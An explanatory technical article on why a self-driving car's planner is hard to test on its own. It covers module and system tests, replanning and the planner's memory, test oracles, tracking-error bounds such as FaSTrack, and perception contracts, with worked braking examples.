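# Why it is hard to test a self-driving car's planner on its own

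## How a modular driving system works and how its planner is tested

A self-driving car's driving system is the software that turns sensor data into steering, throttle and brake commands. A modular driving system divides this work among several programs, called modules. Perception finds the objects around the car, prediction estimates where they will go, planning works out where the car should be at each moment of the next few seconds, and control produces the commands that move the car. The planning module, or planner, therefore determines most of what other road users would call the car's behaviour, such as stopping, waiting or changing lane. Engineers test the planner both on its own and as part of the whole driving system.

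Much of the public research on modular systems uses two open-source examples: Autoware, which a research group at Nagoya University developed in 2015, and Apollo, which the Chinese company Baidu has developed since 2017. *Open-Source Autonomous Driving Software Platforms* (Jung, Paek and Kong, 2025) compared the two and found that both follow the same basic order of localisation, perception, planning and control. The main alternative is an end-to-end system, which *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines as a single deep learning model that maps sensor inputs directly to driving actions. Such a system has no separate planner to test. A modular system can still contain learned parts. For example, Autoware's *Planning component design* offers a learned planner as an option, with a rule-based one as the default.

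The boundaries between modules also differ between systems. Autoware includes prediction in perception, Apollo runs it as a separate module, and *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) places it inside planning. A "planner test" may therefore include prediction or leave it out.

### One stopped car, module by module

Suppose a self-driving car is travelling at 10 metres per second (36 km/h), and another car is stopped in the same lane, 30 metres ahead of the self-driving car's front bumper.

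Localisation estimates where the self-driving car is. It combines satellite positioning, motion sensors and LiDAR, which measures distances with laser light, and matches the LiDAR measurements against a stored map. It passes on the car's position, orientation, speed and acceleration, and the uncertainty of each estimate. According to Autoware's *Localization component design*, the position error is about 10 centimetres with LiDAR and a detailed map in a built-up area, and about 10 metres with ordinary satellite positioning alone.

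Perception receives camera images, LiDAR points, radar data, the car's own position and the map. A detector finds the stopped vehicle, labels it as a car, and estimates its location and size. A tracker then gives it an identity number, so that detections at successive moments count as one object, and estimates its velocity, which here should be close to zero. Perception also passes on the colours of traffic lights, a simpler set of unlabelled obstacle points, and a grid that marks blind spots, such as the area hidden behind the stopped car. Autoware's *Perception component design* lists "error-free recognition" among its non-goals, and leaves users to pursue it on top of the basic platform.

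Prediction takes the tracked objects and the map, and adds possible future paths for each object, with a probability for each path. For the stopped car, the most likely prediction may be that it stays still, with a smaller probability that it drives off along the lane.

The planner receives the predicted objects, the traffic light states, the car's own position and motion, the map and the route. *DeFT* (Huai, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of planner tests for Apollo, calls the snapshot of messages that the planner processes in one run a "frame". Autoware's default planner first selects a route as a series of lanes, then lays out a rough path with points about a metre apart, and then computes precise positions and speeds. One component, for obstacle stops, brings the speed down to zero short of the stationary car. A validator checks the result before it goes to control.

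The planner's output is a planned trajectory, a list of positions with times. If the car brakes steadily at 2 metres per second squared, its distance along the lane after *t* seconds is 10*t* − *t*² metres, and a shortened version of the planned trajectory looks like this:

| Time from now | Distance along the lane | Planned speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 9 m | 8 m/s |
| 2 s | 16 m | 6 m/s |
| 3 s | 21 m | 4 m/s |
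| 4 s | 24 m | 2 m/s |
| 5 s | 25 m | 0 m/s |

The plan ends with the car at rest, 5 metres short of the obstacle. A real message is longer. In Autoware it usually has about a hundred points, covering 10 seconds in steps of 0.1 seconds, and each point also includes an orientation and an acceleration.

Control takes this trajectory as a reference to follow. According to Autoware's *Control*, it also takes other inputs, including the car's current position and speed from localisation and the current angle of the front wheels. Control computes a steering angle and an acceleration from the difference between where the car is and where the plan puts it. According to Jung and colleagues, Autoware and Apollo both offer separate controllers for steering and speed, and Apollo also offers one that handles both. If a vehicle takes pedal commands, another program converts the acceleration into pedal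 positions.

Only some systems check for the stopped car again after the planner. In the Apollo-based set-up of *Bridging the Gap between Open Source Software and Vehicle Hardware* (2019), the controller does not check for collisions, which lets it run at a high rate. Autoware now has an automatic emergency braking check alongside its controllers that uses perceived objects directly.

### Messages and the replanning cycle

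The modules run at the same time and exchange messages, rather than each waiting for the one before it. In the usual arrangement, described in *Scenario-Based Test Reduction and Prioritization for Multi-Module Autonomous Driving Systems* (2022), each module publishes its output on its own channel and subscribes to the channels it needs. Many Autoware modules run on a timer. According to Autoware's *Task scheduling*, at each tick such a module takes the newest messages available, computes its output and publishes it. If an input has not arrived yet, the module tries again at the next tick.

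The timers run at different rates. In a demonstration run reported in Autoware's *Defining temporal performance metrics on components*, the planner received the car's position 50 times a second and predictions 10 times a second. It sent out a new trajectory 10 times a second, and control issued 33 commands a second. These rates are observations, not requirements, and other designs differ. The example system in *Enabling Level-4 Autonomous Driving on a Single $1k Off-the-Shelf Card* (2021) also plans 10 times a second but sends 100 commands a second to the vehicle.

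The planner produces ten plans a second, so the car in the example moves only about a metre before a new trajectory replaces the one in the table. The control module issues about three commands from each trajectory and then switches to the next. If the stopped car drives off after two seconds, the later plans no longer contain a stop, and the self-driving car never carries out the last three rows of the table.

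Each trajectory extends several seconds ahead, so the controller can use the normally unused part if a message is late or lost. If the planner's software fails, the controller can fall back on the last valid trajectory, trigger an emergency stop or hand over to a safety driver.

Every message is slightly out of date when a module uses it. In the Apollo set-up of Huai and colleagues, the planner typically took about 220 milliseconds to respond, during which a car at 10 metres per second covers 2.2 metres. Messages also take time to travel between modules, and the delay depends on the middleware, the software that carries them. For the largest sensor messages, Jung and colleagues measured delays of about 38 milliseconds with Autoware's middleware and under 2 microseconds with Apollo's, which lets modules read from shared memory. For the smaller messages that ordinary modules exchange, the delay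 was well under a millisecond with either middleware.

Small timing differences also change which messages end up in the same frame. A position update that arrives just before the planner starts a cycle goes into that cycle's frame, but if it arrives just after, the planner uses the previous update. Two runs of the same situation can therefore give the planner slightly different inputs, which matters a good deal for testing.

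### The basic terms of testing

A scenario is a traffic situation that an engineer specifies for a test, including the road, the other road users and the starting conditions. For example, the self-driving car might be travelling at 10 metres per second on a straight road, with a stationary car 30 metres ahead.

A system test runs the whole driving system and evaluates the driven trajectory, which is the path the car actually takes and when it reaches each point. For instance, a simulator generates the camera images and LiDAR points that the stopped car would produce, applies the resulting brake commands to a simulated vehicle, and records where that vehicle stops. Engineers can run the same scenario on a test track with a real car and a dummy obstacle.

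A module test runs one module and supplies its inputs artificially. To test the planner, an engineer can write a message that places a stationary car 30 metres ahead, then add the self-driving car's position, a route and a map. The engineer then runs the planner and examines the planned trajectory. The test doesn't need a camera, LiDAR or brakes.

Both kinds of test need an oracle, a rule that decides whether the test passed. In a system test, a common oracle for collisions compares the recorded positions of the car and every obstacle over time, and fails the test if the car touches one. A planner test has no recorded drive to examine, so its oracle has to check the planned trajectory, as Huai and colleagues point out. For example, it might fail any plan that comes within 2 metres of the stopped car. The plan in the table would pass with 5 metres to spare.

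Tests also differ in whether the planner's output affects its later inputs. In an open-loop test, it does not. Suppose an engineer feeds the planner a recording of a human driver braking for the stopped car. Even if the planner's first trajectory contains no braking, the next frame still shows the recorded car slowing down, because the human driver braked. In a closed-loop test, the car moves according to the planner's output, so each decision changes the next input. If the planner brakes late in a simulator, the next frame shows a smaller gap and a higher speed than if it had braked early, and the planner has to deal with both.

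In a module test, an engineer can either give the planner a fixed series of frames or use a simple simulator that moves the car along each planned trajectory and builds the next frame from the car's new position.

### Why engineers test the planner separately

Researchers have published more on testing whole driving systems than on testing planners. Of the 181 papers that Tang and colleagues collected, 54% were about whole systems, 22% were about perception, and fewer were about planning or control. There are still strong practical reasons to test planners.

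Testing the planner on its own saves money and computation. Road tests require vehicles, fuel, insurance, permits and usually a safety driver. A simulated test of the whole system avoids those expenses, but it still has to produce realistic sensor data and run every module that processes it. In the 2021 example system, perception and localisation took in 100 megabytes of raw sensor data a second and reduced them to 5 megabytes of descriptions. A planner test can start from those descriptions instead of the raw data.

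Repeatability is probably the larger gain, and the best figures for it come from Huai and colleagues. They simulated one of their scenarios 20 times with the same software. Apollo's car had to get past a stationary vehicle near another one that was waiting at a red light. In 16 of the simulations it stopped well behind the waiting vehicle. In others it pulled up alongside, turned left from a lane meant for going straight, and hit the vehicle it had cut off. The developers of Apollo and Autoware confirmed to the researchers that their planners are deterministic, meaning the same input always gives the same output. The variation came from the timing of the messages.

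The researchers then took 658 simulated scenarios that had ended in a collision and ran each of them nine more times. Each round of reruns reproduced between 564 and 598 of the collisions, and only 471 occurred in every round. When the researchers rebuilt the planner's input frames from the messages of the original run and gave them to the planner alone, it produced the faulty trajectory every time in all 658 cases. This reproduced the faulty plan, not the collision itself, but for an engineer checking whether a change to the planner has removed a fault, a test that fails reliably is far more useful than one that fails only sometimes.

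In the same study, one pass of the planner tests, including the work of rebuilding the inputs, took 6% to 13% less time than the simulation for most groups of scenarios and 5% more for one group. Planner tests reduced the time more for failures that do not recur reliably, since an engineer may have to repeat a simulation many times before the collision happens again. Measured by the time needed to reproduce a known failure, planner tests were 44% to 78% faster.

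Finally, a module test helps show which part needs repair. If the car hits the stopped vehicle in a system test, perception may have missed the vehicle, prediction may have wrongly forecast that it would drive away, the planner may have started braking too late, or control may have carried out a good plan badly. Giving the planner a correct description of the scene helps testers check whether the planner was at fault. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) lists easier fault tracing among the main advantages of modular design, along with the freedom to replace one module without rebuilding the rest. Autoware lets companies substitute their own planner while keeping its perception and control, and a company that does so will want to test the new planner before a car depends on it.

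All of these advantages come from testing the planner without the rest of the driving system. An engineer supplies the planner's inputs, and no car has to carry out its plan. What can the engineer conclude about the car when the planner passes or fails such a test?

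## Why a planned trajectory is not the car's behaviour

A planner that passes a test on its own has produced an acceptable planned trajectory. To conclude anything about the car, the engineer has to make assumptions about the parts of the driving system that the test left out. In their survey, Tang and colleagues explain why testing the planner independently is difficult. Its input comes from perception, and its output is a reference for control to follow. Someone observing the whole system would see a different trajectory, the driven one, which also depends on how control and the vehicle carry out the plan.

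They also use this difficulty to explain why so few studies test planners alone. They counted 23 testing techniques for perception but only 8 for planning. The planner studies they found avoid the problem either by testing a dedicated path planner, such as one that an industrial partner provided for a series of studies, or by assuming that perception and control work perfectly. Huang, Zhang and Huang (2023), in *Real-Time Joint Simulation of LiDAR Perception and Motion Planning for Automated Driving*, likewise say that research on path planning assumes a perfect view of the surroundings and instant feedback. They warn that modules developed this way may behave unexpectedly when combined.

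A planner is hard to test on its own because its output changes the situation that its next input describes, and because other parts of the system have to carry out the plan. Artificial inputs alone don't explain the difficulty. Programmers routinely test a sorting function on lists typed by hand, and the results are a good guide to how it will behave in a larger program.

### The driving loop as four equations

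Let time run in steps of a tenth of a second, one for each planning cycle, and let sₜ be the true state of the world at step t. It includes the position and speed of the self-driving car and of everything around it. One turn of the driving loop then looks like this:

| Stage | Equation | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Localisation, perception and prediction | eₜ = E(sₜ) | The true state gives rise to an estimate |
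| Planning | pₜ = P(eₜ, mₜ) | The planner computes a trajectory from the estimate and its memory of earlier cycles |
| Control | cₜ = C(pₜ, eₜ) | Control computes a command from the trajectory and the car's estimated position and speed |
| Vehicle and traffic | sₜ₊₁ = W(sₜ, cₜ) | The vehicle responds to the command, other road users move, and a new true state results |

In Apollo, the estimate eₜ corresponds to what Huai and colleagues call a frame. The memory mₜ mainly holds the previous plan. *MoDitector* (2025), a method for finding failures that a chosen module causes, uses similar notation for the command cₜ. For simplicity, the equations ignore the delays between modules.

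The planned trajectory is pₜ. The driven trajectory is the sequence of the car's positions in s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. The planner affects the driven trajectory only through C and W.

A module test runs the real P and replaces everything else. The tester writes eₜ directly, so the test doesn't use E. If the test ends when the planner has produced its trajectory, it doesn't use C or W either. If the tester uses a simple simulator that moves the car along each plan, a single rule replaces both C and W: at the next step, the car is exactly where pₜ puts it. This is the assumption of perfect control. The assumption of perfect perception is that eₜ gives the true state, complete and without delay. The memory mₜ starts empty unless the tester fills it.

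### Inputs that depend on earlier plans

Putting the equations together gives the planner's next input:

eₜ₊₁ = E(W(sₜ, C(pₜ, eₜ)))

The plan pₜ appears on the right-hand side, so a realistic series of inputs depends on the planner under test. Suppose the car is travelling at 15 metres per second with a stopped vehicle 40 metres ahead. If the planner brakes at once, at 3 metres per second squared, then after one second the car is moving at 12 metres per second with 26.5 metres left, and it needs a deceleration of 2.7 metres per second squared to stop in time. If the planner waits a second before braking, the car is still moving at 15 metres per second with 25 metres left, and it needs 4.5 metres per second squared. If an engineer tests the late-braking planner on frames recorded with the early-braking one, the frame at one second shows a much easier situation than the late-braking planner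 would have created.

Frames written by hand raise the same problem. They have to fit together physically and also fit the plans the planner produces along the way, which the tester doesn't know in advance. A tester can instead specify the situation and let the frames follow from it. *SafePlanner* (2026), a framework for finding hazardous planner behaviour, takes whole driving scenarios as input. Each scenario combines a series of changes in the car's circumstances with the positions and manoeuvres of the other vehicles.

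A simple closed-loop simulator also builds each frame from the planner's previous output. But if it moves the car exactly along the plan, the car is always where the planner intended. The planner never has to deal with a car that is half a metre off line or slightly too fast, as a planner in a real car constantly does.

### The planner's memory of its last plan

Most planners do not start afresh in every cycle. Control switches to a new trajectory about ten times a second, and if each one began from a slightly different position and speed, the commands would jump and the passengers would feel it. *Method and System for Stitching Planning Trajectories from Consecutive Planning Cycles* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2021), a Baidu patent, describes a way to avoid this. At the end of each cycle, the planner compares the car's actual location with the location the last plan gave for that moment.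 If the two are less than a set distance apart, for example 5 metres, the new plan starts from a point on the old one. Otherwise, it starts from the car's actual state.

The planner starts a new plan from a point about 0.1 to 0.2 seconds ahead on the old one, because the car keeps moving while the planner computes. Zhang and colleagues say the right interval may depend on the vehicle type's system delay. A planner's settings can therefore suit one vehicle but not another, and a test without a vehicle can't show whether they are right.

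Autoware has a similar rule for speed. According to Autoware's *Velocity Smoother*, a new speed plan normally starts from the previously planned speed and acceleration. If the car's current speed differs from the planned speed by more than a set threshold (5.53 metres per second by default), the new plan starts from the current speed instead. The first calculation has no previous plan to use, so it starts from the current speed and an acceleration of zero.

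A tester also gets the first calculation by starting the software and feeding it a single frame. Suppose that in this frame the car is travelling at 15 metres per second, is already braking at 3 metres per second squared, and has 40 metres left to stop. If the planner has its last plan in memory, it continues the braking and the car stops in 37.5 metres. If its memory is empty, it plans from zero acceleration. With a comfort limit that lets braking increase by at most 3 metres per second squared each second, it takes a second to get back to full braking. The planned stop then takes 44.9 metres, so the planner fails on a frame it would have passed with its last plan in memory.

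Huai and colleagues deal with this by running their planner tests in the frames' original order, which restores the planner's internal state step by step. An earlier tool, PlanFuzz, changed the planner's code so that testers could save and reload its state. Both methods need a recorded drive or simulation to supply that state, so a tester who invents a frame would also have to invent a suitable past for it.

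### Judging a trajectory that no car has driven

A test also needs an oracle, and Tang and colleagues point out that nobody has one for the "correct" trajectory. Several trajectories may be acceptable in the same situation. For example, the car can stop behind a stationary vehicle or change lanes, and it can brake gently from far away or firmly from closer up.

Tang and colleagues describe a partial solution, from work on a dedicated path planner, that separates avoidable collisions from unavoidable ones. A collision counts as avoidable if the same system with different settings would not have collided in the same scenario. With this method, testers don't have to define a correct trajectory, and they can identify the collisions that engineers could prevent. But the method requires a planner with adjustable settings, and Tang and colleagues doubt whether such measures apply to other planners.

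Huai and colleagues start from a collision in a simulation of the whole system. They check whether the car followed the planner's output. If it did, they look for a plan containing a point where the collision would occur if the car arrived at the planned time. The planner test then fails whenever the planner reproduces this faulty plan. The method gives a clear pass or fail only because a system test has already shown that there was a collision and that control did not cause it, and a tester who starts with the planner alone knows neither.

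The validator in Autoware checks planned trajectories while the car is driving, and an unsuitable trajectory triggers an emergency procedure or an alternative path. Before the car follows a trajectory, the validator, like a test oracle, has to decide how much room is enough, which depends on how closely the car will follow the plan.

### A plan that passes and a car that crashes

Take the car at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) again, with the stopped vehicle 40 metres ahead. The planner produces a trajectory that brakes steadily at 3 metres per second squared. The stopping distance is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration:

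15² / (2 × 3) = 37.5 metres

The plan ends with the car 2.5 metres short of the stopped vehicle. It passes an oracle that requires no collision, and it would also pass one that requires 2 metres of clearance.

Now suppose that the brakes respond 0.2 seconds late and that control simply repeats the planned deceleration without correcting for the delay. The car covers 3 metres at full speed before it begins to slow down. That leaves 37 metres for a stop that takes 37.5. Its speed at the end of those 37 metres is:

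√(15² − 2 × 3 × 37) = √3 ≈ 1.7 metres per second

The car hits the stopped vehicle at about 6 km/h. The planner test still passes, because the plan is the same.

The tracking error is the difference between the planned and the driven trajectory. When the brakes take hold, the car is only 6 centimetres ahead of its planned position, but it is moving 0.6 metres per second faster than planned. It stays that much faster throughout the braking, so the error grows to 2.7 metres by the moment of impact.

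Some tests do allow for imperfect control. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023), a study of how perception errors affect planning, adds random noise independently to each point of the planner's output. This is more realistic than assuming perfect control, but independent errors can shift the car forward at one moment and back at the next, whereas late braking shifts every later position in the same direction.

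A real driving system would also replan. Suppose the planner computes a new trajectory from the car's actual state at the end of the delay, when the car is still travelling at 15 metres per second with 37 metres left. The new plan needs a deceleration of at least:

15² / (2 × 37) = 3.04 metres per second squared

The required deceleration stays at about 3.04 metres per second squared even if the brakes also respond to the new command 0.2 seconds late. A dry road easily allows this, and even the low friction coefficient of 0.35 that Huang and colleagues used in their simulation would allow 3.4. But if the planner's settings limit braking to 3 metres per second squared, no new plan can stop the car in time. Tang and colleagues list the deceleration needed to avoid a crash among the common safety measures for system tests. In this example, it rises from 2.81 to 3.04 during the delay, passing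 the planner's limit before the brakes respond.

Replanning helps only if the new plan accounts for the error. Under the rule in the Baidu patent, with a threshold of 5 metres, a tracking error of 2.7 metres is too small to make the planner start from the car's actual position. In each cycle, the planner would still plan a stop 2.5 metres short of the obstacle, and the controller would have to correct the error.

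A module test can also be too strict. Suppose the planner's first trajectory brakes at 2.8 metres per second squared. Its stopping distance is 40.2 metres, so a collision oracle fails it. But the car follows this plan for only a tenth of a second before the next one arrives. Even after a full second of braking at 2.8, the car could still avoid the collision if later plans braked at 2.82. A test that adds the brake delay to a single plan but leaves out replanning is too strict in the same way, because it records a collision that a car that could replan and brake at 3.04 would avoid.

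Tang and colleagues argue that a strange output from a neural network in a driving system may not affect the car's behaviour if the system corrects it immediately, but that wrong outputs that continue for a while are likely to cause a collision.

Experiments on another kind of driving software provide evidence of the first kind of error, the false pass. *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) examined networks that steer a car directly from camera images. The researchers measured each network's steering errors on separate images, then let it steer a simulated car and measured how far the car strayed from the centre of its lane. Whenever the two results disagreed, the test on separate images gave the more favourable result. Small steering errors had built up until the car left its lane. In a later study, *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their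 Online Testing?* (2021), tests on separate images again missed many of the safety violations that appeared when the network was steering.

Neither study found that isolated tests err in both directions, although the braking example suggests they can for planners. One likely reason is that a steering network gives a command only for the present moment. A planner's output covers several seconds, and later plans replace most of it, so an isolated test can fail a plan because of a part the car would never have driven.

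### Whether the plan is right and whether the car is safe

A test of the planner alone can show whether its output is right for the input it received, but not whether the car will be safe. The examples show why these two questions, which are easy to confuse, need to be kept separate. In the equations, whether the output is right depends on P, for one estimate and one memory. Safety depends on the whole series of true states, and so on E, P, C and W together.

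A car can crash even when its plan is right for the input the planner received. Suppose perception places a stopped vehicle 43 metres away when it is really 40 metres away. A plan that stops the car after 40.5 metres is right for that input, with 2.5 metres to spare, but the car hits the vehicle. A wrong plan can also be harmless. In simulations by Huai and colleagues, Apollo turned left from a lane meant for going straight and hit another vehicle. On an empty road it would have hit nothing, but the plan would have been just as wrong, and an engineer would still want to fix the fault. A planner test is enough to find such faults, as long as it uses input that the planner could really receive.

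*Mind the Gap!* (2021), a study of how well test results carry over from virtual to physical driving, compares testing a neural network on its own to unit testing ordinary software. Such tests are useful for finding badly trained networks, but the study considers them ineffective for judging how a network will drive, because no one can predict the chain of events that leads from small individual errors to a failure. That argument is about networks that steer, and it is probably too pessimistic for the simple braking example, where a few lines of arithmetic lead from the delay to the crash. However, that arithmetic depends on knowing the size of the delay, which a planner test does not provide.

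Testing the planner on more inputs doesn't show that the car will drive safely. Even if the planner gave the right output for every possible input, the car could still crash because perception missed a vehicle or the brakes were slow. Engineers also need a limit on how wrong the neighbouring modules can be, and plans that leave enough room for errors of that size.

Designers of control software sometimes write down such a limit. Autoware.Auto's *controller design*, from an earlier branch of the Autoware project, requires the controller to keep the car's actual state within a bounded error of the reference at each time step. It assumes that the planner has supplied an appropriate trajectory, just as many planner tests assume that the controller will follow it. In the braking example, a guarantee that the tracking error stays below 2.5 metres would have ruled out the collision, if perception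 had located the stopped vehicle correctly.

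## When separate module tests can support a claim about the whole car

A guaranteed limit on tracking error is an example of a contract, which is a guarantee about a module's output that holds as long as its input meets stated conditions. The best theoretical case for module tests uses contracts. If tests show that perception, planning and control each satisfy their contracts, and each contract guarantees what the next module needs, then the separate results support a claim about the whole car.

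*ScenicProver* (2025), a framework for verifying systems with learned components, defines a contract as an assumption A and a guarantee G, and a run satisfies the contract if A implies G. For a controller, A might be that the plan never brakes harder than 4 metres per second squared, and G that the car stays within 0.3 metres of the plan. If the plan brakes harder than that, the run satisfies the contract no matter how far the car strays. The controller's test results are therefore useful only alongside evidence that the planner's output satisfies A.

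### A rule for safety margins

Consider one moment of a drive and five positions:

| Symbol | Position |
|---|---|
| p | where the plan puts the car |
| q | where the car would be if it carried out the plan exactly, but late because of the system's delay |
| x | where the car really is |
| o | where the obstacle really is |
| ô | where perception reports the obstacle |

Double bars stand for the distance between two positions. Each source of error has a bound:

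Perception: ‖ô − o‖ ≤ a

Control, apart from the delay: ‖x − q‖ ≤ b

Motion during the delay: ‖q − p‖ ≤ d

The planner's contract is to keep more than the sum of these bounds between the car and the reported obstacle:

‖p − ô‖ > a + b + d

If all four statements hold, the car does not touch the obstacle. The proof uses the triangle inequality, which states that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. Going from p to ô by way of q, x and o gives:

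‖p − ô‖ ≤ ‖p − q‖ + ‖q − x‖ + ‖x − o‖ + ‖o − ô‖

Rearranging, and replacing each error with its bound:

‖x − o‖ ≥ ‖p − ô‖ − d − b − a > 0

If the statements hold at every moment, no collision occurs. Real vehicles take up space, so the bounds have to hold for every point on each vehicle.

In the braking example, the car covers 3 metres during the delay. Suppose that perception can also misplace the stopped vehicle by 0.5 metres, and that control adds up to 0.3 metres of tracking error. The plan then needs 3.8 metres of clearance, but it left only 2.5. To stop 3.8 metres short, the car has 36.2 metres in which to brake:

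15² / (2 × 36.2) ≈ 3.11 metres per second squared

In the worst case this car would just touch the stopped vehicle, so the planner should brake very slightly harder. A planner with a braking limit of 3 metres per second squared would instead have to start braking 41.3 metres away, less than a tenth of a second earlier. It can do this only if perception has reported the vehicle by then.

This rule addresses much of the previous section's argument. The tester no longer has to predict which inputs the planner's own decisions will produce, because the bounds cover every situation the car can reach. The errors don't have to be independent either, since the rule adds their worst cases. But the rule rejects some plans that would have been safe, because the errors rarely all reach their limits in the same direction and replanning can correct part of them. The rule also gives no method for finding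 a, b and d.

### Computing the tracking error bound

*FaSTrack* (Herbert, Chen and colleagues, 2017) showed how to compute a tracking error bound before a vehicle moves, using two models of the same vehicle. The planner uses a simple one, which keeps planning fast. In the paper's example, this model is a point that moves at up to 0.5 metres per second along each axis. The other model describes a small four-rotor drone more realistically, with ten variables, including tilt and speed, and allows for wind of up to 0.1 metres per second along each axis.

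The method treats tracking as a chase. The drone tries to stay close to the point, the point tries to escape, and the wind always blows in the worst direction. The researchers calculate the greatest distance that can ever open up:

V(r) = max over γ, min over u, max over t of ℓ(t)

Here r is the initial difference between the drone's state and the point's, γ describes how the point and the wind behave, u stands for the drone's commands, and ℓ(t) is the distance between the drone and the point at time t. If the drone is agile enough to always catch up, V settles at a finite value as the chase gets longer. The smallest such value is the tracking error bound. For this drone, it was 0.81 metres in each direction, provided the drone and the point start together.

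The same calculation produces a controller, stored as a table, that keeps the drone within the bound. The drone can use any controller while it is well inside the bound, but must switch to the stored one at the edge. The planner receives every obstacle enlarged by 0.81 metres. In the simulated flight, the drone stayed within the bound, and the bound never reached an obstacle.

The bound holds for any planner that respects the simple model's limits, so an engineer can test a new planner on its own by checking that it respects those limits and avoids the enlarged obstacles. In a later paper on FaSTrack, Chen, Herbert and colleagues (2021) applied the method to a model of a car. They criticise the common practice of enlarging obstacles by a margin chosen by judgement, because such a margin guarantees nothing. For vehicles that can't keep up with the planning model, no fixed bound exists. The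 researchers instead compute a bound that grows over time, so later parts of a plan need wider margins.

These calculations become very demanding as the number of variables rises. Herbert and colleagues could handle ten variables only by splitting the problem into three smaller ones. In *Certified Hierarchical Planning and Tracking*, Li, Kurtz and colleagues (2026) instead train one neural network to control the vehicle and another to score its tracking error. The training aims for a score that always falls when it is above a set level, whatever the planner asks for and whatever the disturbance. A score that starts below that level then stays below it, which bounds the tracking error. A solver searches for counterexamples, and the training repeats with any it finds. If the solver finds none, the bound holds throughout the region searched, up to the solver's numerical precision. Li and colleagues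 then restrict the planner to states that leave room for this error.

Both methods concern b, the error in following a plan, so perception needs a separate contract. In the 2017 simulation, a virtual sensor revealed every obstacle within 2 metres, and none of the obstacles moved.

### Which perception errors matter

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) introduced Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules for how much distance a car must keep and how it must respond when it gets too close. The Mobileye researchers prove that there are no collisions if all road users follow the rules. A car can only follow them if it knows where the other road users are, so the paper also deals with sensing errors.

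The paper argues that a small position error can be serious. Suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres per second with a stopped vehicle 150 metres ahead. If the vehicle is in the car's lane, the car has to start braking at 3 metres per second squared. If it is at the roadside, the car can carry on. The two positions may be only 5 metres apart, about 3% of the distance to the vehicle. The paper therefore measures sideways position as a fraction of the lane's width, which makes this a large error.

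They judge perception by its effect on the car's choice of action. Let s be the true scene, ŝ the estimated one, π(s) the action the planner chooses for a scene, and Q(s, π(s)) a score for how well that action turns out. For a comfortable ride, they require

Q(s, π(ŝ)) ≥ Q(s, π(s)) − ε

with a probability of at least 1 − δ. In other words, the action chosen from the estimate should nearly always be almost as good as the one chosen from the truth.

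In this model, only two kinds of mistake matter for safety. A miss is a dangerous situation that the system takes for a safe one, and a ghost is the reverse, which may cause hard braking in front of a following car. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020), a later discussion of the same model, gives the example of failing to detect an object 50 metres off the road. This is not a safety failure, because detecting the object would not have changed what the car did.

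The target of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues is one safety-critical mistake in a billion hours of driving. Testing this directly would mean recording 3.3 million cars for a year. They propose three separate sensing systems that vote on whether a situation is dangerous. Suppose each system has a probability of at most p per hour of a miss, and the same for a ghost. Suppose also that two systems make the same kind of mistake together at most c times as often as they would by chance. Then the probability that the vote is wrong is at most:

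6cp²

If c is 1, each system can make one mistake of each kind about every 77,000 hours and the vote still meets the target. The test data required falls from a billion hours to roughly a hundred thousand for each system.

The benefit of the vote then depends on c. If c is 100, each system has to be ten times as reliable, and testing it takes ten times as much data. If the systems always fail together, c is 1/p and the vote brings no benefit. The researchers argue that c is small because different sensors have different weaknesses. Bad weather affects cameras but not radar, and irrelevant metal objects mislead radar but not cameras. Fog affects both cameras and LiDAR, but the researchers expect it to cause missed objects in one and ghost objects in the other. This argument is plausible, but it isn't a measurement of c.

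The proposal also tests perception on recordings of human drivers. The researchers accept that a self-driving car's decisions would change what its sensors detect, but they consider the effect minor and correctable. The effect is probably minor for a car that drives much as people do, but the sensors of a car that brakes late would detect more obstacles at close range and high speed than the recordings contain.

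### Perception contracts

Another way to set the limit is to work backwards from what the rest of the system can tolerate. *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* (Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) starts with a controller that is provably safe when perception is perfect. The proof uses an invariant, a set of safe situations that the car never leaves once inside. For lane keeping, this set might contain the combinations of position and heading from which the steering can keep the car in its lane.

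An estimate is acceptable if the car stays inside the invariant when it acts on that estimate. A perception contract is a formula that relates the true values to the estimated ones and admits only acceptable estimates. In the safety proof, the car starts inside the invariant and its first estimate satisfies the contract, so its first action keeps it inside. The same reasoning applies to every later step. The permitted error depends on the situation, and is larger for a car in the middle of its lane than for one at the edge.

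Formal methods can prove that the car is safe if perception satisfies the contract. Engineers have to test whether perception satisfies it, because a proof would need a formal description of all the images a scene might produce, and none exists. They can run these tests on perception alone.

Astorga and colleagues tried this on a simulated electric vehicle that kept to its lane at about 10 km/h. They generated 24,144 images and divided them into 40 regions by the vehicle's position and heading. For each region, a learning program proposed a contract and a solver looked for estimates that satisfied it but took the vehicle outside the invariant. The original invariant required the vehicle to keep moving towards the centre of the lane. Near the centre, a tiny error could break this rule harmlessly, so the researchers relaxed it there. The program then found contracts for all 40 regions in the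 version that covered a range of speeds, but some lacked a complete proof because the solver used approximations.

The contracts showed which of the perception network's estimates to reject, but they did not make the vehicle safe. In ten regions, some estimates violated the relaxed invariant. When the vehicle was at the lane's edge and facing outwards, perception often failed and the controller drove it off the road. On new images from 800 simulated drives, contracts with the relaxed invariant correctly sorted about 99.9% of estimates in the safer regions, but only 89% in the others, where rejecting bad estimates mattered most.

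In one case, though, checking a module against its contract revealed a fault that a system test could have missed. The perception network mistook a three-lane road for a two-lane one. The error took the vehicle outside the invariant at higher speeds but not at low speed, so a slow test drive would have passed. The estimate failed the contract because it had to be safe at every speed the contract covered. This is an advantage of testing modules against contracts, even though the experiment used a simple steering controller with no separate planner.

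### Missed objects and lasting errors

The margin rule assumes that perception reports every obstacle, even if the reported position is slightly wrong. When perception misses a vehicle, there is no reported position ô to add a margin to. FaSTrack enlarges only the obstacles that the sensors have found.

Some recent methods replace fixed bounds with probabilities. Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, use a set of possible states that contains the true one with a chosen probability, and restrict the system's actions accordingly. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026) bounds the risk from missed detections. Its detection bound excludes the worst situations, in which the robot can't detect hazards reliably, and the method gives those a separate share of the total permitted risk.

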